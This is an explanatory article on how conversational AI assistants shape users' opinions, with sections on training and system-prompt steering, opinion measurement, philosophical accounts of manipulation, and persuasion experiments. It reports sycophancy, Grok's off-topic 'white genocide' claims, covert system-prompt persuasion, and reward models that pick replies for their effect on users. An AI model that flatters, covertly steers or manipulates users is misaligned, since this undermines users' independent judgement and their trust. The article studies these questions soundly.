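# Manipulation of users' opinions by conversational AI and freedom of opinion

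## How a conversational assistant can affect what people think

A conversational assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, is a program that answers users in dialogue. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. People use assistants to write letters and code, plan trips and look things up, and sometimes to ask what to think about a war, a vaccine or a tax. The answers can change what a person thinks. An assistant may argue openly for a position, favor one side without saying so, or agree with whatever the user already believes.

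Article 19(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference. This raises the question of when an assistant's influence goes beyond the ordinary influence of teachers and newspapers and becomes interference.

### Where an answer comes from

The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the making of an assistant into three layers. In the first, a model learns from text. In the second, a developer turns that model into a tool that follows instructions. In the third, a company builds the tool into a product with features such as search and memory. Any of these layers can slant the assistant's answers, and different people control each one.

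In the first layer, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. The model's output follows the patterns in that text, so a view that is common in the text will tend to be common in the output. If nine in ten documents about a minor border dispute come from one of the two countries, the model will probably describe the dispute in that country's terms, including its place names, even if nobody at the developer has heard of the dispute. The Council of Europe gives a real and much larger example, in which English dominates the training data and speakers of less-documented languages get poorer information as a result. A developer can also deliberately favour a view when choosing which text to keep, and a government or campaign that publishes on a large enough scale could, at least in principle, change what text there is to collect.

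A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer post-trains it. Typically the developer gives the model examples of good answers, collects ratings of its attempts from people or other models, and adjusts it to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The developer also adds filters that make the assistant decline certain requests. Post-training is probably the most direct way to influence the opinions an assistant expresses, because the rating instructions can determine how it handles abortion or immigration and whether it offers a view at all. It can also make a model better at changing minds. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the Oxford academic Simon (2026) describes a large British experiment in which post-training for persuasion mattered more than the size of the model.

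Post-training also produces the best-documented unintended bias, which researchers call sycophancy. If the ratings reward answers that users like, the model drifts towards flattering users and mirroring their beliefs. Filters carry a different risk, since a government can press for them or require them by law. The Council of Europe warns that badly designed filters can turn into undue influence or manipulation and, at worst, censorship.

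A company can offer the public an assistant built on a model that another company trained, and still steer its answers through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally do not see. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For some users, they used the system prompt to instruct the assistant to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) when a conversation offered a natural opening. It was supposed to do this in passing, at most once in a relevant session.

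The assistant argued the two sides differently, even though the instructions had the same form. When it argued for basic income, it often did so directly and left out the drawbacks, but when it argued against, it often described the policy's supposed benefits before raising doubts. So even a company that biases its assistant on purpose may get a somewhat different bias from the one it intended.

Steering can also be crude, as in May 2025, when Grok began putting claims about a so-called "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate a wider worry, that a company could change its system prompt or training to shift the beliefs of millions of users much less visibly.

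Many assistants now search the web before they answer and pass the text of the pages they find to the model, which writes its answer from them. The company chooses the search engine and which sources to prefer. Outsiders can influence the answer too, because anyone can publish a page for the assistant to find. A government or a marketing firm could put up dozens of pages with the same claim on a subject that few others have written about. Answers can also lean one way without anyone planning it, because the pages that come up first may happen to share an outlook.

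Users could catch some of this by opening the sources, but the Council of Europe notes that assistants often attribute claims to the wrong source or to none. Many users do not look anyway. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports a survey of 27 countries and territories in which 9% of people said they get news from chatbots and 4% said they always or often click through to the original. Fewer than half of those who get news from chatbots therefore say they regularly click through, and people may overstate how often they check.

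Stored memory is the newest of these influences. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, learn their user's preferences and remember past conversations and decisions. Memory spares people from repeating themselves, but it also means that two people who type the same question may get different answers, because of what each said months ago or because of a gender or identity that the system has inferred. The Council of Europe is particularly concerned about how these influences combine. Post-training may reward a model for pleasing people in general, and memory then adds details of what pleases a particular user. In that case, the user has helped to slant the answers, most likely without knowing it.

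Advertisers have recently become another interested party. OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that it chooses advertisements in ChatGPT to fit the current conversation and, in some countries and with some settings, the user's wider history. It also says it labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence those answers. The Council of Europe observes that even regulators and technical experts see little of what happens at the product layer, so outsiders have little means of checking such promises.

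### Measuring a change of opinion

An opinion, which psychologists call an attitude, is a view that a person holds on any matter, whether political, moral, religious or factual. Researchers cannot observe opinions directly, so they ask people to rate them on a numerical scale. Velez and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that the government should provide a basic income, whether they supported one of $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. They combined the answers, each on a five-point scale, into one index. Other studies use a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). Both methods rely on what people report, and someone may shade an answer to please the researcher. A change of opinion may also last only a few days, so in the more careful studies, researchers ask again some weeks later.

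People's opinions can change during a study because of the news, talks with friends, or simply thinking about a question twice, so comparing their answers before and after a conversation doesn't show that the conversation changed them. Researchers therefore assign people at random either to the persuasive conversation or to a control group, which has a neutral conversation or none. In the basic income experiment, people in the control group chatted about their impressions of autumn. Random assignment means the groups start out alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else. If their opinions differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the conversation caused the difference.

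In a hypothetical experiment, ten people rate a proposal to lower the voting age to 16 on a scale from 0 to 100. They are randomly split into two groups of five, and both groups average 48. One group then talks with an assistant that argues for the proposal, while the other talks with the same assistant about gardening. Afterwards, both groups rate the proposal again.

| Group | Ratings afterwards | Average | In favour (above 50) |
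|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 50 | 2 of 5 |
| Persuasive conversation | 26, 44, 56, 64, 90 | 56 | 3 of 5 |

The second group rose by 8 points, but the control group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the conversation accounts for 6 of those 8 points.

Whether 6 points is a lot depends on how much people differ anyway, which the standard deviation measures. In the control group, the distances from the average of 50 are 30, 10, 0, 10 and 30. Their squares are 900, 100, 0, 100 and 900, which average 400, so the standard deviation is the square root of 400, or 20. The effect is therefore 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3 standard deviations. This unit lets readers compare studies that used different scales.

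The last column reports the same result as the share of people who favour the proposal, which is 40% in the control group and 60% in the other group. This gap of 20 percentage points sounds much larger than 6 points on the scale, but it comes from just one more person being past the midpoint. Real results also look different depending on the measure. In the basic income experiment, a single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on the five-point scale. The shift is 21 percentage points if support for the $1,500 payment counts as a yes vote and every other answer as a no.

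Simon reports that conversations in the British experiment moved people by about 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, relative to a control group. People sometimes call these percentage points, but the figure means that the average person moved a tenth of the way along the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

With only ten participants, luck could easily produce a gap of 6 points. Published experiments use hundreds or thousands of people and give a range around each estimate. For the 0.36 figure, which rests on 1,406 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.41. (If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated in this way would contain the true effect.)

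Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to discuss a set topic with an assistant that has been instructed to persuade them. These experiments measure the effect of a persuasive conversation, but not how often people would have one if left to themselves. Measuring that requires a field experiment, which follows people through days or weeks of more ordinary use. Velez and colleagues point out that survey experiments could also underestimate the assistant's influence, because participants meet an unfamiliar assistant once, whereas in real life people return to an assistant they know, and it may know a good deal about them.

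### How dialogue differs from an advertisement or a news feed

A television advertisement gives every viewer the same words and cannot respond to objections, while an assistant can answer each doubt a user types. This seems to make the assistant more persuasive. According to Simon, conversation in the British experiment was about 41% to 52% more persuasive than single static messages, depending on the model. The user can also benefit from the exchange by asking the assistant for the other side's best case.

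The exchange is also private. Rival campaigns, journalists and regulators can watch a broadcast advertisement and reply to it. A social media feed is more personal, but other people can see most of the posts in it. An assistant writes its answer for one reader, which the Council of Europe calls an "audience of one". If the answer misleads, nobody else is there to object, and another person who asked the same question may have received a different answer.

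The Reuters Institute describes getting news from a chatbot as a deliberate act, while people on social media often run into news by accident. In its survey, 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The survey cannot show whether people use chatbots because they trust them or come to trust them through use. A third of those who use chatbots for news say they ask them how reliable a news source is, which gives the assistant some influence over what they believe from other sources too.

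Users also limit an assistant's influence by choosing the subject, and they seldom choose politics. A company whose assistant brings up politics unprompted, as Grok did, risks users noticing and switching to another assistant.

### How many people use assistants

OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at more than 1 billion weekly active users in August 2026. By December the figure was about 1.2 billion, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The number of actual people is probably somewhat lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own research acknowledges this problem. Surveys avoid the double counting but go out of date quickly. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*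 (2025) found that weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% in a year across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Relatively few people get news from assistants. In 2026 the Reuters Institute found that 10% of people did so in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% called AI their main source. The University of Oxford reports that these figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, so they are weak evidence about people who are not online. Getting news this way is more common among the young (17% in the youngest age group, 5% in the oldest) and among people who place themselves very far to the left or right (16% and 15%).

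Ten per cent is probably an underestimate of how many people see political or moral content in an assistant's answers, because the survey picks up people who think of themselves as getting news. Someone who asks for help with a pension and also gets a remark about state benefits would probably not mention it.

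## Persuasion, manipulation and selective framing told apart

Suppose a city is about to vote on a congestion charge (a fee for driving into the centre), and an undecided resident asks an assistant about it. The assistant could report how traffic changed in other cities, invent a study, play on the resident's guilt, or put the benefits first and the drawbacks last. Any of these might change the resident's opinion, but most people would object to some much more than others.

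### Six kinds of influence

Rational persuasion gives people reasons and lets them judge those reasons for themselves. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) adds that the persuader's goals must be transparent. Rational persuasion can also involve emotion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, Google DeepMind and several universities, 2024) points out that good deliberation takes relevant emotions into account. For example, a description of a child's asthma attack can be a fair part of an argument about exhaust fumes.

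Manipulation bypasses or corrupts a person's judgement. An assistant that told a resident "your neighbours will despise you if you vote no" would probably be manipulating them, although philosophers disagree about why.

Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, for example by citing a made-up traffic study. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. Much manipulation involves no deception, such as making someone feel excessive guilt without giving them a false belief.

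Coercion changes a person's options. An employer who threatens to sack anyone who votes against the charge gives the staff worse options, but they can still think clearly about them. Manipulation leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", according to the philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Coercion matters less here than the other kinds of influence, because threats can change how people vote without changing what they believe, and an assistant that only answers questions has little to threaten anyone with.

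A nudge is a small, deliberate change in how someone presents a choice, meant to lead people to a better decision without removing any option. In the standard example, a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level. An AI assistant's suggested follow-up questions could also work as nudges. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative.

Selective framing means choosing which true facts, words and emphases to present so that one conclusion looks more natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with "a 90% survival rate" than the same operation with "a 10% fatality rate". Similarly, an assistant could say that a fifth of households would pay a congestion charge, or that four-fifths would pay nothing. Framing is not in itself deception, because every statement is true, but a sufficiently one-sided selection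 can leave someone with a false belief, and a person who arranges this on purpose has deceived them.

Some framing is unavoidable because any answer has to put something first, but a company cannot use this to excuse a slant that it chose. Some defenders of nudges disagree, and conclude that deliberate framing cannot be manipulative because some framing is inevitable. Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who cannot help bumping into people on a packed underground train but is still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The example does not settle how to judge a slant that nobody chose.

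Real conversations mix these kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise but also shames a client about their body.

### Five test cases

Five versions of the resident's conversation help to show how theories of manipulation differ.

1. The assistant says that it will argue for the charge, and it supports its case with true and relevant facts.
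2. The assistant says that it will argue for the charge, but it supports its case with invented facts. The company may have ordered this, or the model may have produced a plausible falsehood by itself.
3. The resident asks for a neutral summary. Every sentence in the summary is accurate, but the benefits get more space and warmer words than the costs. Nobody intended this lean, which comes from the text that the model learned from.
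4. The company has secretly told the assistant, through the system prompt, to favour the charge. The assistant says nothing false. Velez and colleagues built an assistant with secret instructions of this kind for their basic income experiment.
5. The assistant agrees with whatever the resident already believes. A neighbour with the opposite view gets agreement too.

### What makes an influence manipulative

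Probably the most influential account of manipulation in writing about technology defines it as hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended this account in 2019. By hidden, they mean that people are not consciously aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. They also require that someone intends it. Current AI research still draws on the idea. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often but not always covert.

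Case 4 fits this account best, since the resident has no easy way to discover the secret instruction. In case 2 the assistant is open about its aim, but someone who ordered the invented facts would be hiding how the argument works. In case 3 the resident may be just as unaware of the lean, but nobody is hiding it.

The main counterexamples are cases of manipulation that the target can see. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels the trip. Klenk adds an online example in which Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, yet she begins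 to doubt her decision not to have children.

Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that people who see the pressure and give in have acted on a bad reason, or were coerced if they really could not resist. This reply keeps the definition intact, but it implies that an obvious guilt trip is never manipulation, and most people use the word more broadly than that.

Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. That puts part of the burden on the victim. Requiring manipulation to be hidden would also mean that the slanted answers in case 4 would no longer count as manipulation once the company disclosed its instruction, even if they went on changing people's minds.

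On another account, manipulation bypasses reason, but it is hard to say what "bypass" means. If it means leaving out deliberation entirely, hypnosis would count, as would subliminal advertising if it worked as well as people imagine, but what Janice's father did would not, because Janice thought hard about what he said. If it means getting past conscious deliberation, the account covers far too much. Klenk (2024) gives the counterexample of testimony in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. People accept a great deal from sources they trust without working through the reasons, and they are not manipulated by doing so. This is a serious problem for applying the account to assistants, because many users trust an answer without opening its sources. Under the second meaning, even a correct answer about a train time could count as manipulation.

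Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant. Manipulating someone means trying to make their state of mind fall short of these standards. The standard for attention matters most for assistants, because it lets the account cover some selective framing. If the company in case 4 wants the assistant to dwell on a benefit that the company itself considers trivial, it is trying to misdirect the resident's attention, even though every sentence is true. A company that sincerely thinks the benefit is important is harder to accuse of manipulation, because Noggle judges the attempt by the manipulator's own view of what is true or appropriate. Even so, such a company may be relying on the resident's false belief that the assistant is impartial.

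Nagging is a counterexample to this account. A teenager who asks for a phone every day until a parent gives in has not tricked the parent into any false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle responded with a broader theory, in which manipulation works by inducing some kind of mistake, including giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince other philosophers. The problem is probably smaller for opinions than for actions, since nagging can get a parent to buy a phone but is less likely to convince them that buying it was wise.

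Klenk defines manipulative action by how the manipulator chooses a method. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. The manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this carelessness and later indifference, because manipulators often plan carefully and are careless only about revealing reasons.

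Surprisingly, this account implies that the assistant in case 1 could be manipulative even though it is open about its aim and every fact it states is true. Suppose a developer post-trains a model purely to change as many minds as possible, and the model uses true facts because they work best. Its influence would be manipulative because the same training would have produced lies if lies had worked better. An assistant that selects facts because they bear on the question would not be manipulating anyone, even if it said exactly the same words. The distinction has some practical importance, since the researchers in the British experiment that Simon describes did post-train models for persuasion.

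The main objection to Klenk's account is that it covers too much. Klenk uses Noggle's example of a job applicant who wears a smart suit to show that an influence can be neither rational persuasion nor coercion and still not look like manipulation. But the applicant wants to make a good impression and probably does not care whether the suit reveals any reason to hire them, so they seem to meet both of Klenk's conditions for manipulation. Klenk accepts that a great many sales would also count as manipulative, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. That reply is consistent, but it means that calling an assistant manipulative is no longer enough to show that anyone should object to it.

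Definitions of manipulation have met so many counterexamples that some philosophers doubt any will work. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that cases of manipulation resemble one another to different degrees and that the concept has no sharp boundary. Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that makes people complain and asking whether it is objectionable.

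### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Manipulators usually intend to influence others, and several definitions require this intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), on chatbots and European law, lists an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to do so, and a belief that one could deny it afterwards. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's theory as centred on the influencer because it defines a manipulative act by what the influencer intends. Under such definitions, case 3 does not involve manipulation, and case 5 probably doesn't either, unless the assistant itself can have intentions.

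In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) propose a definition of intent that can be applied to a system without claiming that it has a mind. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They also report a test by Henry Ashton, based on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

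An assistant that flatters the resident could have answered differently, and it can read the resident's reply. Showing that it foresees the effect of its flattery is much harder, because a tester would have to know what the model predicts about the resident. Carroll and colleagues note that a language model's representation of the world is often implicit and hard to access.

Incentives are easier to study. Carroll and colleagues define a system as having an incentive for a behavior if that behavior would increase its reward during training. If raters reward agreement, the model has an incentive to agree, whatever the developer wanted. An incentive does not prove manipulation, since the model may never act on it. A model can also behave manipulatively without an incentive, by imitating manipulative people in its training text.

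Some philosophers think a person can manipulate others without fully intending to. Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator intends to achieve some aim and is reckless about how. Klenk gives the example of a website owner whose software tests several page designs and automatically keeps the one that sells most. The winning design may be deceptive, although the owner only wanted more sales and never chose to trick anybody.

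Klenk allows "aim" to mean function so that the account covers automated systems. The function of a "watch next video" suggestion may be to keep people watching, whatever any particular engineer intended. In case 5, if post-training rewarded agreement because users liked it, the function of the agreement is to please the resident, not to reveal reasons. It would therefore count as manipulation even though nobody wanted to change the resident's opinion of the charge.

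This reading runs into difficulty if machines cannot aim to reveal reasons at all, a possibility Klenk raised, because everything they do to influence people would then be manipulative. Klenk later conceded that this result would be unhelpful, because it would erase the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. Applying the functional reading consistently may avoid this result. If a developer rewards answers for being accurate and relevant, revealing reasons is at least part of the answers' function.

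*AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. The definition does not require intention, on the grounds that the many people who help to make an assistant may together produce a manipulative effect that none of them planned. It covers case 3 if the summary changes what the resident thinks. But hardly anyone is fully aware of what shapes their views, so the definition could also cover much ordinary teaching and journalism.

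In the 2024 Google DeepMind paper, El-Sayed and colleagues call an assistant's output rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to do this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the user's decision-making. These definitions depend on what an output is likely to do, rather than on intention as other definitions do, so a tester can apply them to a transcript without knowing what anyone at the company wanted.

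Two years later, Akbulut and colleagues defined manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. However, they measure a model's tendency to manipulate by how often it uses manipulative cues, so they do not have to show that anything was deliberate. In their view, the process of manipulation always does some harm, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation, but the outcome is harmful only if the attempt works and the change is bad for the person. *How to think about freedom of thought (and opinion)* (Teo, 2024) takes a similar position about human rights, arguing that what counts as manipulation should not depend on proof of its effects on particular individuals.

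A transcript alone is not always enough to tell persuasion from manipulation. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. In case 4, if the assistant gives only relevant and true facts, its answers could meet the 2024 definition of rational persuasion despite the secret instruction. The 2026 paper avoids this by requiring transparent goals, but a tester with only the transcript cannot check them.

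### Where the accounts agree and split

The table applies each definition to the five cases. The sources of the definitions do not discuss these cases, and some entries are open to argument.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Noggle (1996) | Klenk | El-Sayed and colleagues | Cheong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open argument, true facts | No | No | No | Only if effect alone drives the choice of facts | No | No |
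| 2. Open argument, invented facts | Yes, if someone intended the invention | Not on a strict reading | Yes, if someone intended the invention | Yes, if nobody cared whether the facts were true | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Accurate summary, unintended lean | No | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps, if the lean is strong | Yes, if it affects the user's view |
| 4. Secret instruction | Yes | Depends on the answers | Yes, if the company exploits the user's trust in the assistant's impartiality | Yes, if the company would use whatever works | Depends on the answers | Yes |
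| 5. Agreement with the user | No | Perhaps | No | Yes, if training rewarded agreement for pleasing users | Probably | Yes, if it affects the user's view |

The accounts agree most about open argument with true facts, where only Klenk's leaves room for doubt. They agree almost as much about deliberately invented facts. The strict version of the bypassing-reason account does not count this as manipulation, because the resident still reasons, though from false premises. This seems a good reason to reject the strict version.

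Case 4 counts as manipulation under most of the accounts. The doubts arise mainly under the two that cover how the answers influence the resident but not what the company is hiding. Anyone who thinks secret steering is wrong even when every answer is accurate and relevant therefore needs an account that covers the company's conduct as well as the assistant's words.

The accounts disagree most about cases 3 and 5, mainly over intention. Case 5 is more plausibly manipulation, because training may have rewarded the agreement for its effect on users, while the lean in case 3 serves no purpose. But case 3 would become very close to case 4 if the company measured the lean in its summaries, found that it favoured the charge, and kept it because it liked the result, even though the summary would be unchanged. A developer that knows its assistant flatters people and leaves it that way because they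 come back more often is at least reckless in Baron's sense. People outside the company would usually need internal documents to find out about either decision.

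## How assistants change minds by open argument

Most people would find little to object to in an assistant that says it will argue for a congestion charge and then does so with true and relevant facts. Researchers have measured this kind of influence more thoroughly than any other, because it suits survey experiments. Assistants are good at open argument, and they seem to persuade mainly by making many factual claims. The conditions that make them most persuasive also tend to make them produce more false claims. An assistant arguing openly can therefore shift from true facts to invented ones without anyone asking it to.

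### The British experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the large British study that Simon describes, which consisted of three experiments with 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Simon puts the number of people at more than 42,000, probably because some took part more than once. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, had between two and ten exchanges with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and then rated the statement again. The average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid.

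Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved them by 6.1 points relative to the control group, while a conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and about 10.5. The back-and-forth itself may not explain the difference. Seven exchanges probably contain much more text than 200 words, so the people who talked to the model may have read more arguments.

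### What makes a model more persuasive

The researchers compared four things that a developer or a campaign could change: the model's size, post-training, instructions, and information about the user.

The researchers measured a model's size by the computing power used in the first stage of its training. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. If that trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the leading models of May 2025 would gain about 3.2 points on top of their 10.6. The trend held among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, but size and persuasiveness were not reliably linked among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods.

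Post-training seems to have made OpenAI's GPT-4o more persuasive without making it larger. The March 2025 version moved people's opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, though the researchers believe that the two are the same size and differ only in post-training. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. OpenAI presumably did not update GPT-4o to win political arguments, but the update seems to have increased its persuasiveness slightly more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

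Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also post-trained models specifically to persuade. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment did not measurably change how persuasive the models were. A reward model worked better. The researchers trained this second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the user. At every turn, the assistant drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the user most.

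Two open models (models that anyone can download and modify) moved people by 7.3 points without the reward model, which added another 2.3 points. In the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the smaller one, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, so a group that wants a persuasive assistant does not need a large company's help or permission. The reward model added only about 0.6 points to the companies' own models, perhaps because their drafts were more alike and gave it less to choose from.

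This method comes close to what Klenk calls manipulation, because the system picks each reply purely for its predicted effect on the user's opinion.

Changing a model's instructions is much cheaper than retraining it, and instructions affected persuasion about as much as training did. With a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, models shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, a gain of 27% and more than any other strategy achieved. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about personal experiences and listens without judging. Human canvassers have had lasting success with long personal conversations, so the method may work less well when a machine uses it. The researchers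 suggest that people may find an AI less empathic.

Personalisation, or adapting arguments to what the persuader knows about someone, has worried people at least since the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claiming to have targeted individual voters in 2016. The researchers tried three versions. They gave the model the participant's initial rating and reasons, trained models on conversations that included nine further facts such as age, gender and party, and let the reward model use all of this to choose replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than 1 point in any experiment.

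Personalisation can only help if different people respond to different arguments, so the small gain suggests that much the same arguments work on nearly everyone. But the comparison may understate the effect of personal attention, because even the assistant without personal information read and answered each user's objections. The experiment also did not test what an assistant might do with months of stored conversations, which contain far more than nine facts.

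### Assistants against skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who had good reasons to try hard. Members of the public talked by text with either a person or an AI about one of ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The best performers in each group won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the ten questions.

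| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the questions seven days ahead | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to provide information | About 13 |

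The coaching tool let 43 returning debaters practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote more and made more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was small enough to be due to chance. No individual debater, canvasser or member of the public had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

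The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Its advantage over the best human persuaders therefore seems to depend on how much it can write in a few minutes. This is less alarming than the headline result, but it offers little reassurance in practice because commercial assistants are not limited to human speed.

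The comparison covers text conversations between strangers, which suit a language model. Politicians, experienced salespeople, a friend or a family doctor might have done better than debaters.

The later study tested models from several companies, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. The average effect was about 13 points, compared with roughly 10 in the earlier British experiment. This does not prove that newer models are more persuasive, because the AI in the later study always used the information strategy, while the earlier figure is an average over eight strategies.

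### Why the number of claims matters

Researchers in both projects counted checkable claims, such as a figure for how far traffic fell in another city. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call the number of such claims in a conversation its information density. They used GPT-4o to count the claims in about 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. At that rate, 15 extra claims would add about 4.5 points. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all combinations of model, training and instructions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

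The later experiments support the same explanation. The limit on length and speed cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People then rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

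This evidence doesn't quite prove that the claims themselves persuade people. The researchers randomly assigned instructions and speed limits, and each of these changes more than the number of claims. For example, an AI that has to write shorter replies writes less of everything. However, when the researchers analyzed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims predicted persuasion better, which suggests that length alone isn't responsible.

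It is still unclear why more claims should help. Each claim may add a little weight to the case. A long list is also more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person cares about. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims at all. The explanation affects whether the influence is legitimate. Someone who changes their mind because of an argument they care about has responded to a reason, while someone who is impressed by the length of the list is relying on a mental shortcut. El-Sayed and colleagues count exploiting such shortcuts as manipulation if it is likely to make people's decisions worse.

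The speed of the replies may also leave people less time to think of counterarguments. If that were a large part of the effect, opinions should revert faster after a conversation with an AI than after one with a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues checked months later and found no sign of faster reversion.

### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

Most of the claims in the British experiment were true. A fact-checking model with access to web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. Human fact-checkers who rated a sample of the claims largely agreed with the model's ratings.

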